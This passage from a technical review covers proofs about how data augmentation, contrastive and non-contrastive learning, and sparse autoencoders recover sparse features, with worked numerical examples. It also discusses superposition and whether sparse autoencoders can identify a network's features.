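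Li and colleagues trained the image network VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Without augmentation, the network classified 63.7% of test images correctly. Cutout raised this to 66.9%, Mixup to 67.4%, random cropping to 69.3% and CutMix to 71.5%. CutMix's top ranking agrees with the theory, but Mixup's gain of 3.7 percentage points is larger than expected from a theorem that predicts no change on ordinary test images. Accuracy is also an indirect test, since it does not measure whether the networks trained with cropping or CutMix learned more features per class.

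## Proofs for contrastive self-supervised learning

Data augmentation changes how many of a class's features a network learns in the multi-view model. Wen and Li prove that in contrastive learning, which uses no labels, augmentation can determine whether a network learns any atoms of the sparse coding model at all. Gradient descent finds every atom with a suitable augmentation, but without one the network encodes the noise.

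### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each input, such as two crops of the same photograph. These copies form a *positive pair*, and copies of different inputs form *negative pairs*. The network f turns every copy into a list of numbers, its *representation*. Training should make the representations similar within positive pairs and dissimilar within negative pairs. Wen and Li use the loss

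−τ log( e^(S⁺/τ) / (e^(S⁺/τ) + Σₙ e^(Sₙ/τ)) ),

where S⁺ is the inner product of the two representations in a positive pair, Sₙ is the inner product of the first one with the representation of negative example n, and the *temperature* τ sets the scale. This is the usual loss of a classifier that has to pick the true partner out of a line-up. With τ = 1 and ten negative examples, the loss is 2.4 if all the similarities are zero, and it falls to about 0.07 if S⁺ rises to 5.

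The loss lets the network identify the partner by any property that the two copies share and other inputs lack. Researchers therefore test the learned representations afterwards by freezing the network and fitting a linear model to them on a labelled task.

### Rare atoms under heavy noise

Wen and Li's model has D orthogonal atoms in d dimensions, where d is much larger than D. The code entries are independent, and each is −1, 0 or +1, with probability p of order (log log D)/D of being non-zero. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² of order √(log D)/D in each coordinate. No atom has a large entry in any coordinate, so each atom spreads over much of the input.

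With D = 10,000 atoms and d = 100 million dimensions (again ignoring constants), a typical input has about two active atoms, so the signal has a length of about 1.5. The noise has a length of about 174 but contributes only about 0.017 along any single atom.

The network has D^1.01 neurons, about 11,000 in the example, of the form

hᵢ(x) = ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − bᵢ) − ReLU(−⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − bᵢ).

Such a neuron outputs zero when its reading is between −bᵢ and bᵢ, and otherwise its output has the same sign as the reading. The representation is the vector of all the neurons' outputs.

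The augmentation, *RandomMask*, tosses a fair coin for each coordinate. One copy, x⁺, keeps the coordinates that came up heads, and the other, x⁺⁺, keeps the rest. Each copy doubles the coordinates it keeps and sets the others to zero. For example, if the first and last coordinates of (1.6, 1.4, 0.5, 0.6) come up heads, the copies are (3.2, 0, 0, 1.2) and (0, 2.8, 1.0, 0). The negative examples are not masked.

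### Why masking removes the noise and keeps the atoms

A positive pair moves each active neuron towards x⁺ in proportion to the neuron's response to x⁺⁺. At the start the biases are zero, so that response is ⟨wᵢ, x⁺⁺⟩. The inputs in a negative pair are independent of each other, so negative pairs have almost no average effect yet. The average push on the neuron is therefore Cwᵢ, where C is the average of the matrix x⁺(x⁺⁺)ᵀ.

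Without augmentation, x⁺ and x⁺⁺ are the same input, and C is the covariance matrix

C = pMMᵀ + σ²I.

A neuron's component along an atom then grows at rate p + σ², and its component along any direction perpendicular to the atoms grows at rate σ². In the example, these rates are 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The perpendicular directions, which contain only noise, outnumber the atoms 10,000 to 1, so almost all of a random starting vector lies along them.

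With masking, the entry of x⁺(x⁺⁺)ᵀ in row r and column s is non-zero only if the coin for coordinate r came up heads and the coin for coordinate s came up tails. When r ≠ s, this happens a quarter of the time, and the two doublings multiply the entry by four, so its average is the same as without masking. When r = s, it never happens, so masking sets the diagonal of the covariance matrix to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged.

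The noise is independent across coordinates, so its contribution, σ²I, lies entirely on the diagonal and disappears. An atom spread over many coordinates contributes almost entirely off the diagonal. In the example, the growth rate along an atom is still 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, and along the noise directions it is practically zero.

The augmentation makes the unwanted parts of the two copies independent of each other but keeps the wanted part in both, and the network then learns only from what the copies still share. Wen and Li call this *feature decoupling*.

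The argument needs atoms that are spread across coordinates, because an atom on a single coordinate would contribute only to the diagonal, and the mask would remove it together with the noise. The theorem on attacks that change every coordinate needs nearly the opposite kind of dictionary. The contrastive argument also requires the noise to differ between the two halves of the input. Two crops of a photograph usually have the same colours, so cropping does not decouple colour. In Wen and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained with cropping alone kept a dense mixture of colour features, and distorting the colours removed part of it.

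### Without augmentation, the representation follows the noise

Theorem 3.2 covers training in which both members of a positive pair are the same unaltered input. The loss goes to zero, but for a typical new input x = Mz + ξ, the cosine similarity between f(x) and f(ξ) is at least 1 − 1/poly(D), up to logarithmic factors. The representation therefore points in almost the same direction as it would if the atoms were absent.

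The noise makes it very easy to find an input's partner. In the example, the inner product of an input's noise with itself is about 30,000, while its inner product with another input's noise is typically about 3 in magnitude. The atoms identify an input less well because other inputs contain them too.

Corollary 3.3 gives the consequence for a later task. If the target is y = ⟨w*, z⟩, with label weights wⱼ* of similar size, a linear model on the frozen representation has a squared error of at least a constant, however many labelled examples it gets. (The paper also prints a bound for two-class labels under which accuracy goes to zero. That cannot be literally true, since reversing every answer would then give a nearly perfect classifier.)

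The theorem describes what happens at very large D. The atoms lose their growth advantage only because p/σ² goes to zero, which happens extremely slowly. The ratio is 0.73 in the example and still about 0.36 at D = 10¹⁰⁰. Wen and Li write that their theory allows a wider range of parameters, and more noise would make the effect clearer at moderate D.

### With masking, every atom gets its own neurons

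The proof for training with RandomMask has three stages. In the first, the biases are zero, and the neurons' components along the atoms grow while those along the noise hardly change. In the example, the part of a neuron along the atoms starts at a hundredth of the length of the rest and reaches the same length after about 21,000/η steps, where η is the step size.

This stage finds only the space that the atoms span. Each neuron's components along the atoms all grow at the same rate, so the neuron is still a random blend of all the atoms, and a threshold is needed to separate them. Wen and Li reset each bias to √(2 log D/D) times the neuron's length, or 0.043 times in the example, and then raise it gradually. From then on, each neuron keeps the few atoms along which it happened to start with an unusually large component, much as in the supervised proof. The negative pairs matter in the last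 stage, when a neuron that responds strongly to its atom also responds to negative examples that contain the atom, which cancels further growth.

Theorem 3.4 describes the weights between D^1.01/η and D^1.99/η steps. Each neuron has the form

wᵢ = Σ_{j in Nᵢ} αᵢⱼMⱼ + (small components along the other atoms) + (small components along the noise directions),

where Nᵢ contains at most a constant number of atoms. The component along any other atom is a vanishing fraction of ‖wᵢ‖/√D, and along any noise direction a vanishing fraction of ‖wᵢ‖/√d. Every atom has at least one neuron for which Nᵢ contains that atom alone.

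These limits are just tight enough for recovery. Each of the D small atom components has a square well below ‖wᵢ‖²/D, so together they make up a vanishing share of the neuron's squared length. The same holds for the d noise components. The cosine similarity between a single-atom neuron and its atom therefore goes to 1. The theorem gives only upper limits on these small components, so it neither establishes nor rules out a dense mixture like the one in *Feature Purification*.

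The thresholds also remove the noise from the output, so adding the noise to the signal changes the representation by only about 1/√D (0.01 in the example), although the noise is over a hundred times longer than the signal. Corollary 3.5 shows that a linear model on the representation needs only about D^1.001 labelled examples (ignoring logarithmic factors) to bring the regression error close to zero, and that accuracy is also close to 1 on a two-class version of the task. A linear model on the raw inputs could not do this even with the right atoms, because the noise along all the atoms adds up to a standard deviation of 1.7, compared with 1.5 for the signal.

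The supervised theorem requires the atoms to influence the label, but the contrastive theorem does not, because training uses no labels. Wen and Li set the biases by hand and leave the analysis of trained biases open. In their synthetic experiments, they report that the biases rise during training with augmentation and fall without it. As in the supervised proof, the guarantee that every atom has its own neuron needs a very large D.

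### Why a nonlinear network separates the atoms

The first stage of Wen and Li's proof is linear and finds only a subspace. *Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization* (Tian, 2022) shows what a purely linear network can learn. Each step of gradient descent on a contrastive loss also increases the weighted spread between different inputs minus the spread between copies of the same input. The weights are largest for pairs of different inputs that the network still maps close together. Tian holds these weights fixed and proves that almost every local optimum of a deep linear network keeps only the direction of the data with the greatest weighted variation, no matter how many neurons the network has.

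A ReLU changes which weights are best. In Tian's data model, the simplest form of sparse coding, every input is a positive multiple of one of several perpendicular atoms, without noise, and augmentation changes only the multiple. Suppose half of the inputs equal the atom M₁, the other half equal the atom M₂, and the network has one neuron whose weight vector w has length 1. A linear neuron separates the two groups best with w = (M₁ − M₂)/√2, which gives outputs of 0.71 and −0.71. A ReLU turns −0.71 into zero, which halves the gap, so the neuron does better with w = M₁, which gives 1 and 0.

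Tian proves that a single ReLU neuron always converges to one atom in this model. While more than one component is positive, training drives one of them to zero, where it stays, and this repeats until only one is left. The random initialization influences which atom remains. The result for several neurons is much weaker. At any local optimum with a positive objective, either all active neurons have the same atom or the weight matrix has rank above one. In the second case neurons may mix atoms, and the result does not guarantee that every atom has a neuron. In real training the pair weights change together with the network, an interaction Tian leaves for future work.

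### Why negative pairs matter

Methods such as BYOL and SimSiam learn useful image features from positive pairs alone. This is surprising, because a network that gives every input the same representation minimizes such a *non-contrastive* loss. *Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* (Pokle, Tian and colleagues, 2022) proves that avoiding this collapse is not enough to guarantee good features, contrary to a common guess. The proof covers a small case of the sparse coding model in which each input is a single atom, each atom is a single coordinate, there is no noise, and the network has as many neurons as atoms.

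Column j of the weight matrix W is then the representation of atom j, if its entries are not negative. Suppose there are two atoms, and the correct matrix has columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another matrix has columns (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All four columns have length 1, so whenever an atom survives in both copies, the similarity within the positive pair is 1 for either matrix. Both matrices therefore have the same non-contrastive loss, as does every matrix with positive entries and columns of length 1. Infinitely many of these matrices have not collapsed, since different atoms have different representations, but every neuron in them responds to every atom.

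A contrastive loss also penalises similarity between different inputs, which is 0.96 for the second matrix and 0 for the correct one. Non-negative columns can be perpendicular only if no two of them have non-zero entries in the same row. In a square matrix with columns of length 1, each neuron must then respond to exactly one atom. Pokle and colleagues conclude that the optima of the contrastive loss are exactly the true dictionary with its atoms in any order.

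Pokle and colleagues mask the two copies independently, whereas Wen and Li use complementary masks. With independent masks, a single-coordinate atom can survive in both copies, but so can the noise. On average, these masks only rescale the covariance matrix without clearing its diagonal, so they would not decouple the heavy noise in Wen and Li's model. In Pokle and colleagues' simulations, where the noise is small, independent masks worked better than complementary ones.

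Training may not reach an optimum. Pokle and colleagues also prove that a linear network trained without negative pairs can only learn combinations of its random starting weights. With ReLU neurons and single-coordinate atoms, a modified algorithm that rescales the weights at every step converges to the true atoms, but only if every weight starts within 1/(10D) of its correct value, where D is the number of atoms. For 10,000 atoms, each neuron then starts within a distance of 0.001 of its atom.

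The simulations used 10 atoms in 50 dimensions and scored each atom by its highest cosine similarity with any neuron. When each atom was active in 20% of inputs, the worst-matched atom reached 0.90 with a simplified contrastive method and 0.45 with a simplified SimSiam. At 30%, these fell to 0.57 and 0.37, so contrastive learning also had trouble when the codes were less sparse. Its best-matched atoms reached 0.94, just below Chen and colleagues' cut-off for recovery.

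### The prediction head

Non-contrastive methods usually add a *prediction head*, a small trainable layer that transforms one copy's representation before it is compared with the other's. The head could learn to leave its input unchanged, and the collapsed solutions remain optimal, yet in practice training avoids them. *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Wen and Li, 2022) explains why for data with two features, a strong one and a weak one, where the strong feature appears more often or with a larger magnitude.

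Without a head, they prove, all neurons learn the strong feature, even if normalisation prevents the outputs from becoming constant. With a head, some neurons learn the strong feature first, and the head then passes their output to the slower neurons. This has two consequences:

- *Substitution.* The slower neurons no longer need the strong feature to match the other copy, so they learn it more slowly.
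- *Acceleration.* The borrowed strong feature becomes a factor in the slower neurons' gradient, which speeds up their learning of the weak feature.

In the supervised multi-view proof, by contrast, learning one feature removes the gradient that would have taught the network the other. Acceleration also requires normalising the outputs and treating the second copy's representation as a fixed target. If either is missing, all neurons learn the strong feature.

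In this account, the head matters only for part of training and returns to the identity matrix once the network has learned both features. Experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 partly support this. Wen and Li started the head as the identity and trained only its off-diagonal entries, which grew and then shrank. These networks learned about as well as networks with an ordinary head, and much better than networks whose head stayed at the identity throughout.

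This is harder to reconcile with the simulations of Pokle and colleagues, in which adding a trainable linear head did not fix training from a random start. From a warm start, the head raised the similarity of the worst-matched atom from about 0.7 to 0.87. The heads in these simulations were initialized randomly rather than at the identity, but Wen and Li found that both kinds worked well on real images, so the head's initialization alone probably does not explain the difference. A proof for two features also leaves open whether a head can recover a whole dictionary.

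### Rare atoms

Wen and Li assume that all atoms are equally common, which is very unlikely for real features. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets atom j appear with probability proportional to εⱼ. Its network has a simplified attention layer before the neurons, and each input is a sequence of tokens, each a sparse sum of atoms plus noise. The paper uses no masking. It assumes that the two members of a positive pair contain the same atoms with the same signs and have independent noise, so the theorem takes the result of feature decoupling as given.

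In the early stage, each component grows at a rate proportional to its atom's frequency. Ignoring weight decay, a neuron's component along an atom grows tenfold in the time its component along an atom twice as common grows a hundredfold. Theorem 3.1 describes the end of training in terms of r, the frequency of the rarest atom divided by that of the most common one. The upper bound on the weight a neuron gives to an atom is proportional to the atom's frequency. A neuron may contain up to about D^(1 − r²) atoms, and for each atom, at least about m/D^(1/r²) of the m neurons are devoted to that atom alone. A random starting component has a chance of about 1/D^(1/r²) of being at least 1/r times as large as a usual winner's, which has the same exponent, 1/r².

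For 10,000 atoms, again ignoring constants, the bounds give:

| Frequency ratio r | Most atoms in one neuron | Neurons needed to guarantee one per atom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 87,000 |
| 0.7 | 110 | 150 million |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10¹⁶ |

These are worst-case bounds, and training may do much better. But they show how much the recovery guarantee depends on equal frequencies. Even at a mild ratio of one half, the theorem no longer guarantees single-atom neurons in any network that anyone could build.

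Liao and colleagues analyse a remedy that temporarily switches off the smallest neurons. At each step, the algorithm computes the representations without the fraction α of neurons with the smallest weights, then applies the resulting update to all neurons. The smallest neurons tend to be those for rare atoms. Without them, the network handles inputs with rare atoms badly, so these inputs influence the update more. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that the weight on the rarest atom then no longer depends on r, and that at least about m/D neurons learn only this atom. In the example, the number of neurons needed falls back to about 10,000. The proof assumes that all other atoms have similar weights and that the algorithm switches off only neurons for the rarest one. They argue informally that the process would then repeat for the next rarest atom.

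They also tested the method on image sets in which some classes have many more examples than others. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class is 100 times the size of its smallest, pruning raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 47.1% to 54.9%. The accuracy gap between the most common and the rarest fifth of classes shrank from 7.1 to 4.4 percentage points. On the equivalent version of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 81.3% but the gap hardly changed (5.7 and 5.6 points), so the common classes must have gained about as much as the rare ones. The theory predicts a gain mainly for rare features, but a rare class may consist largely of common features.

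A simulation with known atoms is a more direct test. Liao and colleagues planted five common and four rare atoms in 500 dimensions and trained 24 neurons. Rare atoms were harder to learn, as predicted, and every single-atom neuron that the paper lists aligns with a common atom. Its main example has a squared cosine similarity of about 0.3 with its atom, or a cosine similarity of about 0.55. This neuron is clearly specialised, since its similarity to the other eight atoms is negligible, but most of its squared norm lies outside the span of the nine atoms.

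## When features outnumber neurons: why a second, sparse decomposition is needed

The supervised theorem of Allen-Zhu and Li and the contrastive theorem of Wen and Li both assume more neurons than atoms and show that, by the end of training, every atom has at least one neuron to itself. Zhou and Klindt prove a similar result for classifiers with exactly as many neurons as latent variables. Each neuron encodes one latent if the activations cannot be negative and the solution has the lowest average squared activation among equally accurate solutions, with the spread within classes held fixed.

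We can read the features of such networks directly from their neurons. A sparse autoencoder trained on the hidden layer could group neurons that learned the same atom and separate the atoms in the few neurons that learned two, but it would add little else.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models, and gives two reasons why features might not line up with neurons. The first is that in some layers nothing singles out the individual coordinates. We could multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, and the model would produce the same outputs. This is the same ambiguity as between M and MQ. If it were the only problem, a dictionary with as many atoms as dimensions would solve it.

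The other reason for a second decomposition is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. No change of coordinates can then give each feature its own coordinate, so we need more directions than dimensions. With that many directions, infinitely many codes reproduce each activation vector, and we need sparsity to choose among them.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weak evidence of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, point out that if we rotate two perpendicular features 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features are still perpendicular. They also describe experiments by Gurnee and co-authors on language models, in which single neurons responded to a compound word and to unrelated phrases, while the sum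 of three neurons picked out the compound almost perfectly. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the experiments were not meant to show that there were more features than neurons.

### Five features in two dimensions

Five atoms of length 1 lie in the plane at angles of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Neighbouring atoms have an inner product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring atoms have an inner product of −0.81. The activation vector is the sum of the active atoms. To read the features back, we take its inner product with each atom, subtract 0.31, and replace negative results with zero. The table gives the inner products before the subtraction, for features of strength 1.

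| Active | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 | Atom 4 | Atom 5 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | Feature 1 at 0.69 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 | Features 1 and 2 at 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Feature 2 at 0.31 |

When one feature is active, the threshold removes the interference but understates the feature's strength. When two neighbouring features are active, their interference happens to cancel exactly what the threshold subtracts. When features 1 and 3 are active, the readout detects neither and falsely detects feature 2.

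A better readout would not help, because M₁ + M₃ = 0.62M₂, so features 1 and 3 active together at strength 1 produce the same activation as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. By the spark condition, the activation determines the code if at most one feature is active, but not if two are.

Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way. If each feature is independently active on 10% of inputs, exactly one is active on 33% of inputs, and one of the failing pairs occurs on about 4%. Whether this is a good way to store five features therefore depends on how rarely they are active.

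### When training produces superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested this with a small network that compresses a list of feature values z into fewer numbers, h = Wz, and rebuilds the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions. The training loss is the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers designated as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

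- *Dense features.* The network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three.
- *80% sparsity.* It stored the four most important features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth.
- *90% sparsity.* It stored all five as a pentagon.

A calculation in the survey by Shi and colleagues shows why a network might store two sparse features in one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently present with probability p, at strength 1. If the network stores one feature and always outputs zero for the other, its average squared error is p. If it stores both as h = z₁ − z₂, it can recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are present, when h and both outputs are zero. The average squared error is therefore 2p². For p = 0.1, the errors are 0.1 without sharing and 0.02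 with it. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

The ReLU is essential because a linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear readout cannot remove the interference when a feature is absent.

In larger toy models, features that shared dimensions formed regular shapes such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. As sparsity and importance varied, features switched abruptly between having their own dimension, sharing one and being dropped. The shapes depend on the set-up, and the survey by Shi and colleagues describes later toy models in which correlated features formed clusters and cycles instead.

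These experiments show that gradient descent can produce superposition, but the network receives the features as its input and is trained to reproduce each one. The experiments therefore do not test whether a network would first find the features in raw data, which is the subject of the recovery theorems. Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

### Reading features back in higher dimensions

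Interference is much milder in high dimensions because many directions can be nearly perpendicular. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, two random directions have an inner product of about 0.03 in magnitude. No arrangement can do much better, because at least one pair must have an inner product of at least 0.03 in magnitude.

But interference adds up. If 28 features are active at strength 1, the reading for an absent feature is typically about 0.17 in magnitude. A threshold of 0.5 would remove most of these readings, but about 14 of the almost 10,000 absent features would still exceed it by chance, so the readout would include them along with the 28 real ones.

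A method that searches for the sparsest code does better than a single linear map. Results from *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, guarantee that it finds the exact code if the directions are suitable and the layer's width is of order k log(d/k), where d is the number of features and k the number active. Here that width is about 165, ignoring constants. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, the width a single linear map needs to work for every combination of active features grows almost as fast as k².

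The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder is a linear map followed by a threshold, so it is closer to the simple readout than to the search. Even if each activation has a unique sparse code, the encoder may not be able to compute that code.

### The links from data to latents

To conclude that a sparse autoencoder's latents are a network's real features, we would need five things to be true:

1. The data are made of sparse features.
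2. Training stores these features in the activations as a sum of directions.
3. Only one sparse decomposition of the activations exists.
4. Training the autoencoder finds that decomposition.
5. The network uses those directions to compute its output.

All these theorems assume that the data has sparse features, and no theorem can prove that it does. Zhou and Klindt call the existence of a true sparse model of the data "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle." I think this is too pessimistic, because researchers can at least test some consequences of the assumption on real data.

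Linear storage has been proved for the two-layer networks studied by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Wen and Li, but these networks have enough neurons for every atom. The evidence that training produces superposition comes mainly from toy models.

The strongest proofs are about uniqueness. Hillar and Sommer's theorem allows more atoms than dimensions, but it requires a great variety of noiseless activations. Proofs about training the autoencoder are partial. For example, Chen and colleagues' proof covers a simplified algorithm.

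There is no proof that the network uses the directions a sparse decomposition finds, and uniqueness of the decomposition would not imply it. The survey by Shi and colleagues cites a relevant result of Hänni and co-authors. In a wide enough one-layer network with suitable random weights, a linear readout can tell whether any given pair of sparse yes-or-no features is present together, even though the network was never trained to compute these combinations and nothing later in it uses them. To show that a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and observe the effect on the output.

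The proofs also don't combine into one end-to-end proof. For example, Hillar and Sommer require activations to be exactly sparse sums, but Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training adds a small dense mixture to the neurons.

### A classifier that preserves sparse codes

*Complete or Sparse* connects linear storage to uniqueness. It uses the model x = g(z) from nonlinear ICA, with n latent variables in z, at most k of them non-zero. The probabilities of the classes are

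p(y | z) = softmax(U\*A\*z),

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The matrix A\* has n columns but only n′ rows, with n′ smaller than n, so the label depends on the latents only through the n′ numbers in A\*z. A classifier computes m numbers h from the input and predicts softmax(Uh).

Theorem 4.4 assumes that m is at least n′, that A\* satisfies the spark condition (any 2k of its columns are linearly independent), and that the classifier has reached the lowest possible loss. Zhou and Klindt prove that the part of h that affects the predictions is then equal to Az for some matrix A that also satisfies the spark condition. Each activation vector therefore has only one k-sparse code. The proof has four steps:

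- *The predictions are exact.* Since m is at least n′, the classifier can match the true probabilities, and the loss is lowest only if it does.
- *The activations are linear in z.* For any two classes, the logarithm of the ratio of their true probabilities is a linear function of z. The classifier's own log-ratio is a linear function of h. The two are equal, so the part of h that the readout uses must be linear in z, which means that the network has undone g.
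- *A and A\* lose the same information.* If Az = 0, the classifier gives all classes the same probability. The true probabilities must then also be equal, which implies A\*z = 0. Since A and A\* have the same rank, they send exactly the same vectors to zero.
- *Sparse codes stay distinct.* Whether two k-sparse codes can share an activation depends only on which vectors the matrix sends to zero, so A inherits the spark condition from A\*.

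The network only has to be an optimal classifier. It does not need to be trained for sparsity or have one neuron per latent. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent reaches the optimum.

The theorem also guarantees less than it may seem to, because the matrix A may be any invertible transformation of A\*. For example, the three atoms at 0, 60 and 120 degrees satisfy the spark condition for k = 1. If A shrinks their vertical coordinate by a factor of 100, the first two atoms become (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.009). No two of the three atoms are parallel, so the condition still holds, and a readout that multiplies the vertical coordinate by 100 makes the same predictions. But the second atom at full strength is now almost equal to the first atom at half strength, so an autoencoder that tolerates an error of 2% could confuse them. Weight decay would discourage such extreme cases, but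 the theorem does not include it.

Recovering z also requires knowing A, which is unknown in practice. Zhou and Klindt tested how much this matters with 16 latents, 8 dimensions and 64 classes. A sparse solver given the learned matrix A recovered the latents almost perfectly when one, two or three were active. Linear regression explained only about half of the variance, as expected when 16 variables pass through 8 dimensions. Dictionary learning, which must find A from the activations alone, produced codes whose average correlation with the true latents was about 0.86 when one latent was active and notably lower when more were. Most of the loss in this experiment therefore came from the search for the dictionary, not from the classifier.

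The superposition in this theorem also differs from the usual account of superposition in language models. The latents outnumber the dimensions because the labels depend on only n′ combinations of the latents, and the network has enough dimensions for all of these combinations. With 1,000 classes, n′ is at most 999. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so n′ may well exceed the width of its layers.

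Theorem 4.2 covers networks that are too narrow, with m smaller than n′. The best encoder is then generally nonlinear in z, so storing the features as a sum of directions would not be optimal. In simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at every width below 8, and both were nearly perfect from 8 upwards. However, the theorem assumes that the latents can vary in all n directions at once, which k-sparse latents cannot do if k is smaller than n. It therefore does not cover networks that are too narrow when the features are sparse, which is the case the superposition hypothesis describes.

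### Extracting features by querying the network

*Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* approaches the problem from the other end, starting from a finished function of the form

f(x) = σ₁(⟨v₁, x⟩) + σ₂(⟨v₂, x⟩) + … + σₙ(⟨vₙ, x⟩).

Each vᵢ is a feature direction of length 1, and σᵢ is an unknown function describing how the output responds to that feature. The paper requires that no two directions are nearly parallel and that no response changes too steeply. It does not require the features to be sparse or incoherent.

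The algorithm evaluates f at inputs it chooses, and the answers can be inexact as long as the error is small at every input. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the number of features, the dimension and the desired precision, among other quantities. The algorithm returns every direction whose response is not close to linear, up to sign and a small error. It also returns a good approximation of f within any chosen distance of the origin.

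The algorithm finds the directions vᵢ by decomposing f into waves. Each term σᵢ(⟨vᵢ, x⟩) of f changes only along vᵢ, so it consists of waves along vᵢ. The waves in f therefore run along at most n directions, even when n is larger than the dimension. The algorithm searches the space of possible waves in stages, narrowing in on the regions that contribute to f.

Feature directions cannot be recovered from linear responses. In the pentagon, ⟨v₁, x⟩ + ⟨v₃, x⟩ equals 0.62⟨v₂, x⟩ at every x, so no experiment could distinguish a response to v₁ and v₃ from a weaker response to v₂. With ReLU responses the two differ at x = v₁, where the first gives ReLU(1) + ReLU(−0.81) = 1 and the second gives 0.62 × 0.31 = 0.19.

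Researchers who have a model's weights could make such queries by inserting arbitrary vectors into a layer and recording a number that the later layers compute. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on activations from ordinary text. Query access probably matters a great deal, because there is substantial evidence that no efficient algorithm can solve the general problem from random examples alone.

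The guarantee also depends on f being close to a sum of responses to single directions. A two-layer network has this form, but the later layers of a language model combine features in more complicated ways. The algorithm returns the directions to which f responds, which need not be the atoms of the data. If a neuron computes ReLU(⟨v₁ + v₂, x⟩ − 1) to detect two features that occur together, the algorithm would return the direction of v₁ + v₂. In the simulation by Shi, Wei and Liang, the neurons had all aligned with the sum of the relevant atoms, so the algorithm would return that sum. The result would correctly describe how the network computes its output, but it would not recover the dictionary.

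## Proofs about sparse autoencoders: when they recover the features and when they fail

Even if a network's activations determine its features, a sparse autoencoder still has to find them. Some theorems about this search describe the *optimum*, the weights with the lowest possible loss. Others describe the *landscape*, the shape of the loss over all possible weights, including places where training could get stuck. Still others follow the *training path* of an algorithm from its random start to its final weights.

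### Features that rarely appear together

Chen and colleagues write the sparse coding model without noise as X = HV. This is X = MZ turned on its side: each row of X is an activation vector, the same row of H is its code, and the rows of V are the atoms. Codes have length 1 and no negative entries. With n atoms, the paper assumes the following:

- At most s atoms are active in any input, and s does not grow with n.
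- The average strength of an atom, over the inputs that contain it, does not shrink towards zero.
- The co-occurrence of any two atoms is far below 1/√n.
- The atoms are incoherent, and their cosine similarities go to zero as n grows.

The limit on co-occurrence is the demanding condition. With a million atoms, the limit is 0.001, so a feature for Paris would have to appear without the feature for France more than 99.9% of the time. If three atoms are active in each input, each atom always appears with two others, and across inputs these must be spread over at least 2,000 different atoms. Independent features easily meet this limit, since any given atom would be present in about two of every million appearances of another.

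To see why low co-occurrence helps, suppose we could average all the inputs that contain atom 1. Any other atom is in at most 0.1% of them. If the atoms are perpendicular and the active ones equally strong, the other atoms together add a vector less than 5% as long as atom 1's contribution. The average then has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with atom 1. If atom 2 were also in all of these inputs, the average would point halfway between atoms 1 and 2.

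The uniqueness proof (Theorem 5.3) makes a related argument precise. Under these conditions H nearly has an inverse, so suitable combinations of the inputs return V up to a small error. Any other factorisation that meets the same conditions must have essentially the same atoms. The theorem allows more atoms than dimensions and, unlike most earlier results, does not assume a random model of the codes. But the theorem is only about the data. The averaging requires knowing which inputs contain the atom, which an autoencoder has to learn.

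### When nobody knows the number of features

Hillar and Sommer compared dictionaries with the same number of atoms. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so Chen and colleagues let the alternative dictionary have any number of atoms. Besides order and scale, this adds another ambiguity, because the alternative dictionary might split one atom into several.

Their definition of identifiability allows for such *feature splitting*. It sorts the atoms of the rival dictionary into separate groups, one for each true atom, and requires each true atom to be close in direction to a nonnegative weighted sum of the atoms in its group. The true dictionary is then the smallest one that explains the data.

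We may learn less about splitting from the theorem than this definition suggests. One way to split an atom is to make two copies and use each on half of the inputs, but the copies have a cosine similarity of 1, which violates incoherence. Another is to write the atom as the sum of two perpendicular parts, but these always appear together, which violates the limit on co-occurrence. The theorem excludes both kinds of split because it compares only dictionaries that meet all its conditions, but training does not restrict an autoencoder to such dictionaries.

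### Setting the threshold by how often a neuron is active

In Allen-Zhu and Li's supervised proof and Wen and Li's contrastive proof, the biases follow a fixed schedule instead of being trained by gradient descent. Chen and colleagues use a similar idea in *Group Bias Adaptation*, a practical method for training autoencoders.

The method gives every neuron a target for how often it should be active. Gradient descent updates the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. About every 50 steps, the algorithm counts how often each neuron was active. It lowers the bias of any neuron that exceeds its target by a fraction of that neuron's largest recent activation, and raises the bias of any neuron that was active on fewer than one input in a million. This avoids a side effect of the usual sparsity penalty, which also shrinks the activations.

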